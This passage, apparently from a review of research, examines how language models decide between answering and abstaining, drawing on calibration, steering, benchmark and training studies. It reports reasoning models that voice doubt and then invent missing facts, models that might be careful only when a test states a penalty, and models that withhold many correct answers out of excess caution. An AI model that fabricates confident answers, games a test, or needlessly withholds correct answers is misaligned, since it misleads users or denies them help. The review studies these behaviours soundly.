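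Models may also learn to be careful only when the instructions mention a penalty, just as students leave blanks in exams with negative marking and guess in all the others. Few users will add a scoring rule to their questions, so a model could do well on the revised benchmarks and still guess in ordinary use.

The scheme also suits long answers poorly. If a model is unsure of three of the 20 claims in a biography, it should omit or flag those three, but the scheme doesn't reward this because it treats the whole answer as a single choice between answering and abstaining.

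Finally, the proposal assumes that developers train their models to do well on leaderboards. This is plausible, and Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 7B showed that rewards can determine whether a model guesses or abstains. But a survey of benchmarks can't show how much those benchmarks influence developers.

### Whether a usable signal exists

Better scoring would help only if models can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues gave early evidence in 2022 that they can. They showed a model its own proposed answer and measured the probability it assigned to "true". They also trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would know the answer. Further training can distort such probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but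 became less so after reinforcement learning.

A model might contain a signal like this without using it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave the model 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded its confidence in each answer, then asked the questions again with abstention as a fifth option. The earlier confidence predicted when the model would abstain much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. At 77% confidence, the model abstained about half the time.

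When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. It therefore gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones, and the accuracy of its answers rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The same researchers tested whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model whose internal activity they could alter. They averaged this activity over 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and separately over 25 on which its preference was weak. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages on 500 other questions. Without the change, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest change towards confidence cut the rate to 7.0%, and the strongest change in the other direction raised it to 66.5%.

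Accuracy on the answered questions changed far less, from 59.2% when the model abstained most to 53.7% when it abstained least. These figures imply that the extra answers were right about 51% of the time, so when it abstained most, the model withheld many answers nearly as good as those it gave.

The researchers found a direction that controls abstention, but their experiment doesn't quite show that it represents the model's confidence in being right. They selected the 50 questions by comparing the model's probability for its best answer with its probability for the abstention option. The direction may therefore partly encode an inclination to abstain. If so, it is not surprising that adding or subtracting it changes how often the model abstains.

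Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched for the parts of a model that produce this inclination. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some were unanswerable because a document the model needed was missing. Just before the model wrote its first token, the researchers took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered (positive) or abstained (negative) in 97.6% of cases.

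This difference was higher for a randomly chosen answerable question than for a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models evidently contained information about which questions they couldn't answer, but often answered them anyway.

The scores are sums of contributions from many components of the network, so Nguyen and colleagues could scale components up and down to see which ones mattered. In a typical model, about 5% of them did. Those that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. The researchers conclude that the push towards abstention is often too late and too weak to reverse the push towards answering.

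They then amplified each group of components up to threefold. Separately, they trained a small network that uses the contributions of both groups to decide whether to abstain.

| Intervention | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify the components that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify the components that favour abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |
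| Let the small network decide | 12.7% | about 25% |

(The last figure follows from the network's overall accuracy of 81.4% if half the questions were answerable, as the other results imply.) Amplifying either group reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other by almost as much. The small network reduces both, so the components must carry information that the model doesn't use in its own decision. The network's advantage in accuracy fell from 12.2 points to 6.9 on two datasets it hadn't trained on.

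The division into two groups is also imprecise. Removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more often rather than less often. Nguyen and colleagues found that these components mainly help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and that this separation broke down without them.

A signal that a question has no answer may not help when the answer exists but the model never learned it. For example, a model could detect that a document is missing but fail to detect that it had never learned Kalai's birthday.

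### Whether models act on it

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving its weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal viewpoint, and some of these are moral dilemmas. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by requesting more details or explaining what was missing.

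No model did well on all the datasets, and larger versions of Llama abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, the reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, which this training targets. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite final answer.

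The rewards used in training may explain this. The developers of the model Tülu 3 published a version from each stage of its training. The early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced it. This is roughly what Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Still, the main comparison covers only two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, and changing the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The language model that graded the responses agreed with human judgements only 88% of the time.

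Newer reasoning models abstain more often when they are wrong, at least when asked to decide whether to show their answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran, who also led the steering study, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose whether to show a user the answer or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran tested four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think, on four sets of questions. In all 16 combinations, the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The same was true of four models without reasoning on two sets of questions, where the gap was 3 to 22 points.

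A gap of this size improves accuracy only modestly. Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions and withholds 20% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It then gives 480 right and 240 wrong answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 67%, but it withholds 120 right answers.

Kumaran also found that the stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later withhold its answer than of whether the answer was right. That alone doesn't mean stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, no matter how accurate the ratings are.

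For the models without reasoning, Kumaran therefore used the probability of the chosen option, which predicted correctness better, and removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with this probability. The remainder still predicted which answers a model would withhold. In a typical case, it was higher for a shown answer than for a withheld one in 64% of random pairs, but higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in only 49%, which is about chance. In these models, a statement such as "I am 90% sure" seems to reflect partly how likely the model is to show an answer rather than withhold it, in addition to the evidence that the answer is right.

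In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested current commercial models on a legal task where a wrong answer can end up in a court filing. Each of the 5,314 questions quoted a passage from a court opinion that cited an earlier case, and the model had to pick what the earlier case had held. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these".

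The six text-generating models still picked a holding in many of those questions, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. All six ran with little or no reasoning, so the results may not hold for the same models at higher reasoning settings. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They picked a holding in 30% to 61% of the questions, with a model called Jev the lowest and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions the highest.

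Jev chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, whereas every text-generating model did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks in the questions with no correct holding, but it abstained at least 660 more times in the questions that had one. Some of those abstentions will also have prevented wrong picks. A law firm might accept this tradeoff, since checking a case takes minutes and citing the wrong one can lead to sanctions. Demir also found that accepting a text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the wrong citations.

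### When the prompt causes the abstention

A prompt can make a model say "I don't know" more often without making it any better at noticing what it doesn't know. In the GPT-4o experiment, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. That warning may have caused some of the 337 lost answers. When Kumaran later removed a similar warning from the other experiment, the models generally abstained less often, but still more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

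Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original wording, Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the threshold. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made the model abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This was a reasonable way to get enough abstentions to study, but Gemma's results therefore come from a prompt chosen because it made the model abstain.

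GPT-4o did respond to the threshold, though it was far too cautious. The researchers' fitted formula implies that, at a confidence of $C$ percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about

$$1.8\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction would switch from usually answering to usually abstaining when the threshold equaled its confidence, $C$. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it switched at a threshold of 46%. If told to answer whenever it was more than 60% sure, it would therefore usually withhold an answer that it gave an 80% chance of being correct.

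*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The tests used 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and some larger ones. The prompt stated the rule with various thresholds, and in half of the comparisons it also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the share of short factual questions on which the models abstained.

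| | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | No rule, with the line | 50%, with the line | 90%, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 small models | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 66% | 66% | 57% | 79% | 80% |

Adding the line had a huge effect on abstention, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost none. Without the line, the small models even abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Abstention also depended on how the rule was worded. At a threshold of 75%, it was 35% with one paraphrase and 10% with another.

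Some decisions also contradicted each other. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% must have a confidence below 50%, so it should decline at 75% too. The small models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. (Stating a threshold might change a model's confidence, as Moon acknowledges, and then the decisions would not strictly conflict.)

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the failure, because the small models did little better when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test, yet its decisions about its own answers barely changed with the threshold.

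Leading models seem to respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that in the *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, four of them abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains, so the answers they gave were right less often than the threshold required.

### What training changes and what it costs

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the small models answer every question, then asked them whether each answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the probability the models gave to "correct" into a calibrated chance of being right, and kept only the answers whose chance was above the threshold. When the models had to answer every question, they got about 47 of every 100 right. The table shows roughly how many right and wrong answers remained with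 each method.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: right / wrong | Outside threshold: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 / 1 | 33 / 13 |
| 75% | 8 / 1 | 14 / 3 |
| 90% | 6 / 2 | 4 / less than 1 |

At 50%, the line in the prompt made the models withhold about 41 of the 47 right answers, compared with 14 for the outside threshold. The outside threshold's advantage was small or uncertain above 50%, and it depended on having known answers for the same kind of question. When Moon calibrated the threshold on one set of trivia questions and used it on another set on more obscure subjects, it did worse at 75% than always abstaining.

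Moon then tried to train the rule into a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. In the training examples, the model was supposed to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold, which was always 50% or 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered 17% instead of 31%. At 75%, it answered 1% and withheld about 95% of the right answers whose estimated chance was above the threshold. After training on four thresholds instead of two, the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should, with 64% answered at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

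Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both trained versions answer about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%. They had apparently learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt, which is roughly what you'd expect if one of the objections to the new scoring is right. The same training with two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the new threshold of 75% than it would have by always abstaining.

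Training a model to state its confidence can also teach it to state the same confidence for nearly every answer. Two of the three versions of OLMo 3 that Moon trained for this almost always gave 29%. That made them less overconfident on average, but a constant number can't be used to decide which answers to trust. Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its stated confidence, and applying a threshold to it gave a useful result.

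Training one model to imitate another that already abstains takes less computation. Demir trained Qwen3-8B on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 legal questions, without using the correct answers, in about 90 minutes on a single graphics card. Qwen3-8B became well calibrated and learned to abstain much as Jev does. A firm that used it should therefore expect it to tend to reject correct holdings, as Jev does.

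Training for a single fixed penalty may be easier than teaching a model to follow any threshold. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and others in which models each trained for one penalty did better than a threshold applied outside the model when the penalty was high. That could suit a clinic that always needs the same penalty. But if abstaining does more harm at night than by day, the clinic would need two models, whereas with an outside threshold it would only have to change a number.
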